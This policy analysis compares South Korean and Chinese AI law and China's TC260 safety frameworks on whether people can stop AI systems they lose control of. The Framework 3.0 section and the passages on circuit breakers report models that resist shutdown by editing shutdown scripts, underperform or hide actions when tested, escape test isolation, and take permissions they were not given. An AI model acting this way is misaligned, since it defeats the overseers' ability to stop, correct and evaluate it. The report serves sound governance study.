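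A bigger difficulty is that the organisation running the AI may not legally be an operator. In Park's example, one company develops hiring software, another resells it, a third uses it to recruit, and a person applies for a job there. The EU's AI Act requires the developer and the recruiting company to protect the applicant. Under the Korean ministry's guidelines, the duties fall on the developer and the reseller, and the recruiting company is a "user" whom they must protect. Park reads the guidelines as treating hospitals, railway companies and companies that run nuclear plants as users too. On that reading, Lee's car-parts maker would be using high-impact AI but would have no duties under Article 34.

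This matters a great deal when a system has to be stopped. If an AI that controls trains misbehaves, the people who can act within seconds are in the railway's control room, while the developer may have no connection to the system once it is installed. With an open-weight model, the developer may not even know who is running it. Park would assign oversight according to the risk. For decisions about rights, the organisation using the AI would have a person make each decision. For physical safety, the developer would supervise the running system so that it could act in an emergency. This second proposal is hard to reconcile with Park's own observation that developers usually have no practical way to intervene once others are using their systems. The EU's division of duties seems more workable. The developer must build a system that people can oversee, and the organisation that runs it must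 have people oversee it.

Park argues that the statute's wording, which refers to businesses that provide products or services "by use of" AI, more naturally describes organisations that use AI in their work. Park also notes that the guidelines do not bind the courts. Eichen, too, describes the category more broadly than Park says the ministry does, and includes companies that provide services with off-the-shelf AI. Until a court rules or the legislature amends the Act, a hospital cannot be sure whether it falls into this category.

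The law is clearer for a company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system. Eichen reports that the guidelines treat such a company as a developer, so it has the duties in both columns of the table. According to Park, the guidelines leave open whether the maker of the underlying model also has duties.

### Investigations, orders and fines

The minister can open a fact-finding investigation on discovering or suspecting a breach, or after a complaint. If the investigation confirms a breach, the minister can order the operator to suspend or correct it. Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024) lists only three failures that can lead to a fine:

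- not telling users in advance that a product or service relies on AI;
- not appointing a local representative, where a foreign company must have one;
- not obeying a suspension or corrective order.

A breach of Article 34 is not on this list. If a company provides high-impact AI that nobody can switch off, the ministry must learn of it, investigate and issue an order, and can fine the company only if it ignores the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Article 35 only asks operators to try to assess the AI's impact on basic rights, and failing to do so leads to neither an order nor a fine.

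The suspension order is narrower than a general power to shut down an AI system. Shin & Kim call it a cease-and-desist order, which suggests that it targets the violation. It would stop the AI itself only if running the AI was the violation or the operator could not comply in any other way. An order also requires a breach, so these provisions would give the minister no obvious ground for one if an operator had met all its duties and still lost control of its system.

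Even this limited enforcement is mostly on hold for now. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, reports that the ministry will generally defer investigations and fines for at least a year from January 2026, except in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. A death caused by an uncontrolled system would therefore fall under the exception, but a near miss probably would not. Eichen notes that the ministry can still issue corrective orders during this period, though with few investigations it will seldom have the facts to justify one. Lee stresses that the duties themselves are not deferred.

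The duties also reach foreign companies, but one with no address or office in Korea needs a local representative only if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year;
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won in the previous year;
- an average of at least a million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year;
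- a previous fine for disobeying an order under the Act.

The representative is the ministry's contact in Korea and helps carry out the measures for high-impact AI. A small foreign supplier of water-treatment software, for example, could owe every duty in Article 34 without having anyone in Korea to answer for it. For the largest companies, the fine is a weak incentive to comply, since 30 million won is 0.003% of the revenue at which the first condition applies.

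The Act also does little for victims. At the November 2026 seminar that Kim Dong-won covered, South Korea was criticized for lacking adequate procedures to decide who is responsible and compensate people when an AI system causes an accident by acting on its own.

### The ethics principles of August 2026

South Korea's most direct official language on human control is in the Korean AI Ethics Principles (*대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙*, 2026), which have no legal force. The government published them on 21 August 2026 under Article 27 of the Act. Their text describes them as voluntary norms that do not replace legislation. They apply to every field and to everyone involved with AI, including organisations that only use it, so their scope is far wider than Article 34's.

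Under the first principle, human-centredness, these parties should define the AI's role and try to ensure that people can intervene "where necessary". An explanatory note headed "controllability" says that people can no longer supervise every step an AI system takes. It suggests setting the system's scope, monitoring it and intervening when needed, and says suppliers should provide ways to check, limit or stop it. Under the principle of reliability, suppliers should also manage what an AI system may access, and be able to detect and respond when it exceeds its authority. Users who see this happen should stop relying on the system and report it.

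Another note, on safety, lists new risks that may arise as AI becomes more autonomous, including AI that deliberately deceives people, evades human control, or copies and spreads itself regardless of what people intend. These are loss-of-control risks in the full sense, and the note recommends that suppliers prepare ways to prevent, limit and respond to them. The nearest equivalent is in the guidelines for Article 32, which, according to Eichen, give loss of control as an example of a safety incident but do not bind companies either.

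The notes also state that they should not be read as adding duties. They could still have some effect, because the government intends to base each sector's ethical standards on them and plans to issue a self-assessment checklist.

### Too weak, or too heavy?

In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Kyoungsic Min argues that the government made its own law ineffective by delaying penalties, keeping the fine nominal and declining to add any field to the high-impact list. Min, a privacy lawyer, expects data protection law to be the main way AI is regulated. The article dates from the draft decree of September 2025. Its points about the fine and the list still stand, but one complaint now looks overstated. Min wrote that a company using AI does not need to take separate measures if the developer has met its obligations, whereas the relief that Eichen describes leaves the company's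 own oversight duty in place.

Civil society groups object more to what the law leaves out. Sangeun Lee (2025), in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*, reported criticism that the decree neglected human rights risks, and one side of the debate called AI "effectively unregulated". Park records that groups including the lawyers' association Minbyun had campaigned for an EU-style law that banned some uses of AI, but the Act bans none. The day after the Act took effect, the groups said it ignored citizens' safety and human rights.

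Business critics see the opposite problem. ITIF complains that the definitions are broad enough to catch ordinary tools and that reporting focuses on process rather than on how systems perform. In a survey, startups said that the burden was excessive and that they were unprepared for it. Park adds that resellers, many of them startups, now have duties that benefit customers who are often larger and better able to look after themselves. Park led the drafting of a proposal that became the model for the government's plan to amend the Act, and so is not a neutral observer, but the criticism follows directly from how the guidelines assign the duties.

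The ministry responds to complaints from business by saying that it practises "minimum regulation", citing the grace period, the help desk and the small number of systems that qualify. Critics cite the same facts as evidence that the law is weak. Both complaints can be true, because the Act requires a good deal of paperwork from companies that build and sell high-impact AI but may require nothing of the organisations that run it.

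Some of these rules may change. The national AI strategy committee has called for amendments to correct the Act's structural flaws. Ahn Se-jun reviews bills from the summer of 2026, including one that would add AI that assigns work or manages staff to the high-impact list. Another would require public bodies to carry out security reviews before using AI and to control what the systems can access, which would place duties directly on organisations that run AI.

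## Do China's binding rules on generative AI reach loss of control?

China's main binding rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, apply when someone offers AI-generated content to the public in mainland China, whereas South Korea's duties depend on the computation behind a model or the field in which a company uses it. Most duties in the Interim Measures concern the content itself. They cover a system that nobody can stop only if something else is also wrong, such as illegal text in its output. Newer rules on AI companions and research ethics, and a 2026 opinion from China's highest court, come a little closer to addressing loss of control.

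### Who the Interim Measures cover

Seven government bodies, led by the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued the Measures in July 2023. Article 2 of the official text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), covers the use of generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video and other content to the public in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public there.

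The lawyers Duan Zhichao, Cai Kemeng and Jin Jin explain in *平衡与发展* (2023) that the government added this exclusion after public comments on its April 2023 draft. It spares developers much of the compliance work during research, and it reassures companies that only want AI to speed up their own office work. The exclusion makes sense for a rule about public content, since an unreleased model can't spread rumours.

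The Measures leave a large gap on loss of control because they impose nothing on a developer during internal use, however capable its model is. Korean lawyers still argue about whether their Act covers internal use, but the Chinese text excludes it. The Measures also seem not to cover a Chinese company that offers its model only to customers abroad, because Article 2 is limited to services for the public in mainland China.

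### Assessment, filing and the duty to stop

Under Article 17 of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (AGORA's English version), a provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator if its service has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for social mobilisation. This duty depends on the service's possible influence on what many people think or do, so it may cover a chatbot that can only talk but not an agent that runs machinery inside one factory.

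Regulators apply the filing system widely. The July 2026 issue of *人工智能月刊*, a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, lists seven completed filings for generative AI services that run on mobile phones.

Article 14 is the closest the Measures come to a shutdown rule. In the translation held by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating or transmitting it and remove it. The provider must also correct the problem, for example by training the model further, and report to the authorities. If users employ the service for illegal activities, the provider must warn them, restrict their functions or suspend their service, keep records and report to the authorities.

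Each paragraph applies to something illegal, either content or a user's conduct, and a few cases show that a model's resistance to its operator does not by itself trigger either paragraph.

| Event | Effect of Article 14 |
|---|---|
| A public chatbot writes banned content, and the provider can block it | The provider must stop the output, remove it, correct the model and report |
| The chatbot goes on writing banned content despite the provider's attempts to block it | The same duties apply, and the provider is in breach while the output continues |
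| An agent keeps running lawful commands after its user orders it to stop | No duty, because there is no illegal content |
| A user directs an agent to break into a company's server | The provider must act against the user and report |
| An agent breaks into the server on its own initiative | Unclear, because no user engaged in the illegal activity |
| A model switches off the monitoring in its developer's laboratory | No duty, because the developer offers no service to the public |

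The second case matters most for the argument that the Measures reach loss of control. Providers cannot obey an order to stop generating something unless they have a working way to stop it, so Article 14 indirectly requires one. But that method only has to stop content. A provider could comply by filtering out the model's answers before users see them, while the model itself keeps running. Blocking the output instead of stopping the model makes little difference for a chatbot, but an agent does harm through its actions. A filter on the text users see would not have stopped an agent from deleting Summer Yue's emails.

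Article 13 weighs slightly against shutting a service down, since it requires providers to keep their services safe, stable and continuous. It does not forbid an emergency stop, but the Measures do not explicitly support a company that shuts down a popular service because the model behaves oddly without producing illegal content.

Where other laws provide no penalty, Article 21 lets officials warn a provider that breaches the rules and order it to correct the breach. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. As in South Korea, they can order a suspension only if there has been a breach, and losing control of a model is not in itself a breach.

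Enforcement also concentrates on content. According to the Merits & Tree bulletin, the CAC announced in July 2026 that the first phase of a campaign against abuses of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. The campaign shows that the regulator can act against AI services quickly and in bulk, but its inspectors have much less practice judging whether a developer can control its model.

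### The risks in the national standard

The Measures leave open what a security assessment should examine, and a technical standard, GB/T 45654-2025, supplies much of the detail. It took effect on 1 November 2025, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, so it binds nobody directly, but a company that wants its filing accepted has good reason to follow the tests that officials know.

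The standard has chapters on training data, on the model and on safety measures. Its Appendix A sets out the main risks of training data and generated content under five headings, which go back to a 2024 technical document that CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The 2024 document divides them into 31 specific risks:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert the state, terrorism, obscenity and harmful false information (8 risks);
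- discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health (9 risks);
- commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or leaking trade secrets (5 risks);
- violations of other people's rights, including harm to health, reputation and privacy (7 risks);
- failure to meet the needs of particular kinds of service (2 risks).

None of the five headings covers autonomy. The last comes closest, because it deals with uses that need a high degree of safety, including automatic control, medical information and critical infrastructure. Its two risks, though, are inaccurate content and unreliable content. It would cover a model that gave a pump controller the wrong pressure, but not one that gave the right figures and kept adjusting the pump after the engineers had told it to stop.

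The 2024 document requires a provider to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks on the list. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought not to answer. Most AI rules don't offer thresholds this clear and checkable. But a model could meet all of them and still ignore an instruction to stop, because the tests never give it a long task and then try to interrupt it.

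The older document went further on loss of control than the list suggests. Under its general provisions, providers were supposed to pay close attention to long-term risks and be cautious about AI that might be able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The passage had no test or threshold, so it's hard to see how a provider could have violated it. The 2025 standard has no chapter of general provisions, and its risk appendix doesn't cover loss of control. Chinese officials have since addressed the subject mostly in voluntary safety frameworks.

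Companies also may not follow the content rules strictly. In its introduction to the standard, CSET questions whether regulators can enforce the more demanding measures, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in the Chinese industry. A duty to test for loss of control would face the same pressure, and the tests would take longer than content tests.

### Companion services

The rules on human-like AI companions have wider triggers. The CAC and four other bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation (2026), the measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public continuing emotional interaction. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2026) notes that they do not cover ordinary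 customer service, question answering or work assistants.

Han Kun lists what obliges a provider to assess its service and send a report to the provincial branch of the CAC:

- it launches a companion service or adds companion features;
- new technology brings a major change to the service;
- the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users;
- the service may pose a risk to national security, the public interest or similar concerns;
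- the authorities specify some other circumstance.

Latham & Watkins, an international law firm, gives the same user thresholds for the final rules and adds that the first assessment must come before launch. Meeting either threshold is enough, so a service with 150,000 monthly users needs an assessment even if it has far fewer than a million accounts.

This combination would suit loss of control rather well. An assessment before launch can come before any harm to the public, and the trigger for major changes applies when a provider replaces the underlying model, after which the same product may behave quite differently. The general risk clause could cover a companion that its provider had trouble restraining. But the rules mainly address a different risk, the effect of companions on their users. Han Kun describes their purpose as keeping users from becoming emotionally dependent on a companion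 or confused about whether it is human. Providers may not design a service to replace social contact, control users psychologically or make them addicted.

The draft that the CAC published in December 2025, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）*, included a stop rule. Article 18 required companion services to offer an easy way out and forbade providers to obstruct users who wanted to leave. When a user asked to leave, by a button or a keyword, the service had to stop promptly. The draft also required a pop-up reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. The wording of the final rules may differ, but under the draft a user's request was enough to trigger the stop rule, and nobody had to show illegal content or damage first. If a similar rule applied to work agents, Yue's first message would have triggered the duty to stop.

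Even so, the draft article only requires a companion app to let a user leave a conversation, which is different from shutting down the system. The app can end one user's session while the model goes on serving everyone else. The article also assumes that the service will end the session when the user presses the button.

In one respect, the final rules require more intervention by the system. In Han Kun's reading, a provider must identify users in danger, and the service must respond to extreme emotions with calming content that encourages users to seek help. If a user clearly faces a threat to life or health, or a major financial loss, the provider must take stronger measures and, if necessary, notify a guardian or emergency contact. Han Kun sees this as a change from treating such AI as a tool that passively produces content.

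### Ethics review and the Cybersecurity Law

Trial measures on AI ethics review, in force since March 2026, treat a system's autonomy as a reason for extra review. Han Kun explains that the measures apply to universities, research institutes, health institutions and companies that carry out AI research and development in China. These organisations set up ethics committees, which review projects first. Outside experts must then review three high-risk kinds of work: highly autonomous decision-making systems for safety-sensitive settings, systems that merge people and machines with a strong effect on emotions or health, and models able to steer public consciousness.

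This partly fills the gap left by the Interim Measures. A company that developed an autonomous controller for a chemical plant would need expert review even if it never offered the system to the public. The gap remains for a general-purpose model in an ordinary software laboratory, because "safety-sensitive" describes the setting, not the model's abilities. A developer could also avoid a second review if it had already completed a filing under the rules on algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI and that filing included an ethics review. Those filings concentrate heavily on content, so the exemption weakens oversight if the ethics review they include is poor.

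Review is also limited in time. Experts can refuse or amend a plan before work begins, but their approval does not stop a system that later behaves in a way nobody planned. Authorities would learn of such a failure slowly, if at all, from the committees' annual reports to a national registration platform.

The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, contains the statute's first clause on AI. Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, build up training data and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. It creates no duties for developers and no penalties, but it gives ministries a statutory basis for writing more specific rules. The law's general provisions on security incidents could still apply if an AI system broke into a network, as they would with a virus.

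### Who pays when an autonomous system does harm

Courts can also hold a company responsible. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published an opinion of 24 articles on disputes involving AI, *最高人民法院关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*. China has no dedicated AI law, as the court notes, so the opinion explains how judges should apply the Civil Code and other existing statutes. When announcing the opinion, the court quoted a speech in which Xi Jinping called for timely improvement of measures to prevent loss of control (失控). The opinion includes controllability among its general aims, but its liability rules deal with ordinary disputes such as cloned voices, invasions of privacy and defamatory output.

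Under its Article 3, a person harmed by AI must show that the defendant was at fault, unless a statute provides for strict liability or presumes fault. A court in Hangzhou had already taken this approach in January 2026. According to Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, a user had asked an AI app about university admissions and received a wrong campus address. The app generated text insisting that the address was right, promising to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and inviting the user to sue. The user sued and lost, and neither side appealed.

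The fault rule exists partly for a practical reason. In *最高法为AI划红线* (2026), the Beijing News columnist Cheng Zijiao reports how Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, explained it. A provider can't predict and check every answer, because what a large model produces depends on its training data, its parameters and the user's prompt. But the provider can act once someone notifies it of a problem.

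Article 7 turns this into a rule. If a model's output violates someone's reputation, privacy or similar rights and that person complains, the provider must promptly take necessary measures, including ceasing to generate the content, or be liable for the resulting damage. The complaint must contain initial evidence and the complainant's real identity. Sun Haoliang, a law professor who does not speak for the court, points out in *规则转译* (2026) that the court adapted an older rule for websites, which dealt with pages stored at a known address. A model stores no such page, so the remedy applies when the model generates the content instead.

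A complaints system works tolerably for a false statement that a chatbot keeps repeating, but it is far too slow for an agent. Yue had only minutes to act, and a stranger whose server an agent had entered might not find out for weeks. However, Jiang Peishan (2026), in *技术不是"免责牌"*, an account of the drafting in the court's own newspaper, reports that the court's adjudication committee would not rule out holding a provider liable without notice where a violation is obvious. This is the "red flag" principle of the Civil Code. A provider that watched its agent damage other people's systems and did nothing would be a natural case for it, although the principle was written for websites and their users.

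#### Which way autonomy counts

Article 3 lists the "degree of autonomy" among the factors judges should weigh in deciding whether someone was at fault, and how seriously. The factors also include the setting, transparency, the likely reach of the harm, what developers and providers did to prevent it and what was technically possible. For users, judges should consider how far the user could foresee and control the damage.

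The article does not settle whether more autonomy makes a provider more or less responsible. A provider could argue that the more autonomous a system is, the less anyone could have foreseen its actions. The victim would answer that the provider chose to sell a system that acts without approval, so it owed more care in limiting that system. The victim's argument fits the article better, because judges must consider which precautions were possible. A spending limit and a reliable way to shut down the program are familiar and cheap, and a provider that left them out of a highly autonomous agent would struggle to show that it was careful.

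Sun's commentary partly supports this reading. It treats the factors in Article 3 as defining the duty of care of developers, providers and users, and adds that risky uses in medicine or finance raise the provider's duty, but the fault rule still applies. Autonomy could raise the duty in the same way, though neither Sun nor the court's announcement says so. The court has tied responsibility to control more directly in copyright. Liu Yan reported in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) that Li Jian, the presiding judge of the court's intellectual property division, said liability should match each party's capacity for control and its duty of care.

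Under that principle, responsibility follows the capacity to control, so a company that has lost control of its system might claim to be less responsible. A sensible judge would look at the time when the company still had control and decided what the system could do. This approach isn't explicit in the opinion, and the first serious case about an agent may well depend on it.

#### Robots, agents and open-source code

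AI embodied in physical products, such as self-driving cars, comes under stricter rules. Sun explains that it falls under product liability, which in Chinese law does not require proof that the producer was at fault. To decide whether such a product is defective, judges consider its nature and purpose, its ability to learn on its own and how much control the user has over it. A household robot that its owner could not switch off could therefore well be found defective. Among China's binding rules, this is probably the closest to a general requirement that people be able to stop an AI system, though it applies only when someone brings a claim for damage.

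Sun justifies the milder rule for generative AI by arguing that such AI mainly produces digital information and causes no direct physical injury. Agents don't fit this division well. An agent that deletes files, spends money or changes a machine's settings does much more than provide information, but it has no physical body that would make it an obvious product. The government's 2026 guidelines on AI agents address such systems but are not liability rules.

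Developers of free software get even more protection. According to *以人为本智能向善* (2026), another article in the court's newspaper, judges may find that developers who provide code modules free under an open-source licence are not liable if they have publicly explained the functions and safety risks. This is a reasonable way to protect volunteers, who can't supervise everyone who downloads their work. But if the developers of an open-source agent such as OpenClaw had published a clear enough warning, the person who installed it could have to bear the loss.

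Victims also have trouble proving their claims, because the company holds the logs that show what an agent did and when somebody tried to stop it. Sun notes that if a party in control of electronic data refuses to produce it without good reason, the court may presume that the other side's claim is true. This gives companies a strong reason to hand over their records but less reason to keep detailed ones in the first place, so a separate duty to log an agent's actions would be useful.

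### The AI law still to come

Scholars have proposed general AI laws that would address control at an earlier stage. *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, a symposium (Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues, 2024), names two, the Scholars' Proposal and version 2.0 of the Model AI Law. The Model Law would create a "negative list" of AI for which a company needs a permit. The Scholars' Proposal would place heavier duties on "critical AI", which includes systems in critical infrastructure. A permit requirement that applied to development as well as sale would cover models still in the laboratory, which the Interim Measures do not cover. Neither text is a government bill, and the symposium's editors record continuing disagreement about the aims, structure and specific rules of any such law.

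*中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, argues against building the law around a list of risks. It acknowledges fears that AI could weaken human autonomy or come to dominate people, but warns that legislators who work from a list treat risks from different stages of the technology as if they would all arrive together. It traces many of the risks to a mismatch between what a system can do and the intelligence that guides it, and argues that the law should match both to the task. The national standard gives this argument some support, because its 31 risks describe a 2023 chatbot and don't cover the agents of 2026. But a regulator would still need something concrete to inspect, and a list is easier to check and update than a judgement about whether capability, intelligence and task fit one another.

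In July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said it would speed up work on the AI law, according to the Merits & Tree bulletin. If the law kept the Interim Measures' exclusion of research and internal use, developers would still have few binding duties before release, apart from ethics review.

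## What do China's AI safety frameworks say about losing control of AI?

The AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary document, gives the fullest official Chinese account of how people might lose control of AI. TC260, the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, publishes it under the guidance of the CAC, the regulator that led the Interim Measures. TC260 released versions in September 2024, 2025 and 2026, each during the government's annual cybersecurity week. The first version treats loss of control as a future possibility, while the third describes models that have already refused to shut down.

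### From a forecast to reported events

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) lists the risk of humans losing control of AI last among its ethical risks, after discrimination and the disruption of the traditional social order. The entry warns that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try to seize control from humans. The framework also uses "loss of control" for more ordinary failures of AI systems in finance, energy or traffic, caused by improper use or an outside attack.

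Version 1.0 offers little against the larger danger. TC260 listed technical measures for each group of risks, but only two for the ethical group. One is to filter training data and check outputs for discrimination. The other is to equip AI in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, with efficient emergency controls. Those controls might include a way to stop the system, but the text doesn't mention one. A program that copied itself from an ordinary software company's servers would fall outside the listed sectors.

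Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. Its preface attributes the update to breakthroughs "beyond expectation", including high-performance reasoning models (Jiang, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, 2025). The new version adds a first step to the scenario, warning that AI could make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it acquires resources, replicates itself and seeks power, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This matters because a series of tests would probably reveal steady progress, but a leap could happen between one test and the next.

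TC260 also added a governing principle that version 1.0 lacked, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to a later expert commentary on the regulator's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development. The commentary also referred to a possible "AI breaking loose" scenario.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released on 14 September, keeps the principle and gives much more concrete evidence for it. Its list of defects in models includes behaviour that departs from what people expect. To complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get round safeguards. It may even deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box in the text describes three kinds of event, which TC260 takes from industry reports:

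- after users told them to shut down a service, some models kept working by altering or disabling the shutdown script;
- some models that detected an evaluation deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better result;
- models trying to raise their test scores exploited weaknesses in the test environment, broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems.

TC260 concludes that such behaviour poses new challenges for controllability, interruptibility and the validity of safety tests. The Singapore AI Safety Institute also treats interruptibility as a separate principle for agents. The box is limited as evidence because it names no model or developer and doesn't separate experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour from events in ordinary use. A regulator would need that distinction to apply the scale of warning levels that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues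 proposed, where an experiment would count as level 1 and an isolated real incident as level 2.

A second box deals with cyberattacks that an agent starts on its own while pursuing a legitimate task. TC260 explains that these can happen because operators give an agent permission to use the network, run programs and change files. If the limits on the model's behaviour, the isolation of its test environment and live monitoring are all too weak, an error in the model's reasoning can lead directly to an action on a real system.

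The new chapter on agents also covers smaller failures. It sorts risks into four groups: identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tool use, and memory. The memory risks include distorted memory that leads to wrong decisions. This fits Summer Yue's case, in which the agent lost her instruction when it summarised its own record. For robots and other embodied AI, TC260 warns that loss of control of one machine could spread through a warehouse, a production line or a fleet.

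Version 3.0 keeps the older, larger scenario of AI escaping human control, which its risk chapter lists at the start among possible effects on society. The preface adds that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed what people can foresee and control. Version 1.0 treated loss of control only as a future ethical risk, whereas Version 3.0 also treats it as a technical defect, which engineers can test for and try to repair.

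| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | AI gains resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to seize control | AI makes a sudden leap in intelligence, then gains resources, copies itself and seeks power | Models reportedly resist shutdown, deceive testers and break out of tests; AI may also speed up its own development |
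| Governing principle | None on loss of control | "Trusted application, preventing loss of control" | The same, with the loss of control of agents as a prominent risk |
| Countermeasures | Emergency controls in key sectors | Human control at critical stages, a final human decision, circuit breakers and one-click control | Laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response; an appendix on managing agents' risks |
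| Grading of risk | A proposal to grade AI systems and register some of them | Five levels, based on three factors | The same three factors, with measures to match each grade |

### Circuit breakers and the final decision

The best-known measures come from version 2.0. Its new appendix on trustworthy AI puts human control first, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The appendix calls for a system of human control at critical stages, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority". It also suggests mechanisms "such as circuit breakers and one-click control" to guard against loss of control in "extreme situations".

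These measures work at different times, and a rule that a person makes the final decision applies before an AI system acts. In a power grid, for example, an agent might recommend cutting off a district, and an engineer would decide whether to do it. How much control this gives people depends on which stages count as critical. If too few do, the agent does most of its work unsupervised. With too many, the people reviewing its requests get tired and start approving them without checking carefully.

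Circuit breakers and one-click control stop a system that is already running. In engineering, a circuit breaker trips automatically when a measurement passes a set limit. One-click control seems to mean a person noticing the trouble and pressing a button. A company would want both, because a breaker can react faster than any person but only to problems its designers foresaw.

The wording that Sheehan and Singer quote doesn't specify who would press the button. It could be the developer, the company that runs the service or a government official. A developer that hosts a model can stop it for every customer, while a customer can usually stop only its own agent. An official would have to order one of them to act, unless companies gave the authorities a direct technical connection.

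The company that runs an AI system is the most likely operator of a circuit breaker, judging by how the frameworks generally divide responsibilities. Version 1.0 assigns technical measures to developers, service providers and users, and version 3.0 also gives each of these groups its own safety responsibilities. *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website (央广网), describes the government's role as improving rules and standards and strengthening monitoring. Companies are to build safety into every step from design to withdrawal, with emergency procedures for finding and handling problems.

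The quoted wording also doesn't define an extreme situation, and an automatic breaker needs a defined trigger. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when an index falls by a fixed percentage. A breaker for an AI agent could count deleted files, attempts to gain extra permissions, or connections to addresses outside an approved list. A breaker that tripped after 20 unapproved deletions would have saved most of Yue's inbox, although nobody would call a deleted inbox an extreme situation. If operators reserve the breaker for catastrophes, they will also get little practice using it.

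The events in version 3.0 show how a poorly designed breaker could fail. A model that can edit its shutdown script can disable a breaker stored in the same place, so the breaker has to be beyond the model's reach. A model that performs worse when it detects a test may look too weak to need a breaker, so it is safer to trigger the breaker by what the system does than by its test scores. Even a breaker that works perfectly on the developer's computers can't stop a copy of the model already running somewhere else.

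Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which includes a translation of the official announcement, reports that version 2.0 has more than 30 measures across development, deployment, operation and use. They include keeping logs and being able to return to an earlier version of a model. An operator that has switched off a misbehaving model needs the logs to find out what the model did and the earlier version to restore a safe service.

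Open-weight models are a harder case because, as TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0, others can remove, weaken or bypass their safety mechanisms, and developers can't update or repair every copy. TC260 also criticises closed models because their makers design the safety mechanisms alone and outsiders can hardly check them. A shutdown button held by the developer would work better for a closed model, but the public would have to take the company's word that it works.

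### Grading the risk

Version 1.0 sorts risks by kind, as DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) notes, while the EU's AI Act sorts them into four levels of seriousness. But it proposes grading AI systems in the future. TC260 suggested that the authorities register systems that reach a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, or that companies use in specific industries, and require protection throughout their life cycle. This proposal resembles South Korea's duties for high-performance and high-impact AI combined. TC260 gave no figure for the threshold, so developers could not tell whether their models would be above it.

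Version 2.0 introduced five levels of risk: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the level depends on where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. Version 3.0 keeps these factors and has an appendix on grading. Wen Yuheng, a scholar of AI law, explains the idea in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026): the more serious the specific risks that appear during innovation, the stronger the safety measures should be.

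The intelligence factor is the most useful for assessing loss-of-control risk, because a very capable model can be hard to restrain whatever its purpose. The other two factors could lower a model's grade. A powerful new model still in internal testing has no customers or field of use, so it would score high on intelligence but low on the other two. It would be graded high-risk if the highest score decided the grade, but it might be graded moderate if officials averaged the scores. The escapes of 2026 began with models in roughly this position.

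Sheehan and Singer find the grading system rather general and "a bit bureaucratic", and note that TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt it. This suits medical and transport systems, which already have regulators. But a general-purpose model in a laboratory has no obvious sector, so it would come under the grading system only through the CAC or a future AI law.

### Why the framework carries no penalty

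TC260 is a standards committee, so it can't create offences or fines. The CAC described version 2.0 of the framework as a technical document of the committee in its announcement, which Geopolitechs translated. TC260 cites no statute that would make any version compulsory, and a company without a circuit breaker doesn't break any rule by ignoring the framework.

The drafters are nonetheless close to the regulator. China's national computer emergency response centre organised the work on version 2.0, and Sheehan and Singer found Alibaba and Huawei in its acknowledgements. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the state news agency's website, TC260 brought in the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, the CAC's own centre for data and technology, research institutes and companies for version 3.0. Companies can therefore expect the officials who supervise them to know the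 text well.

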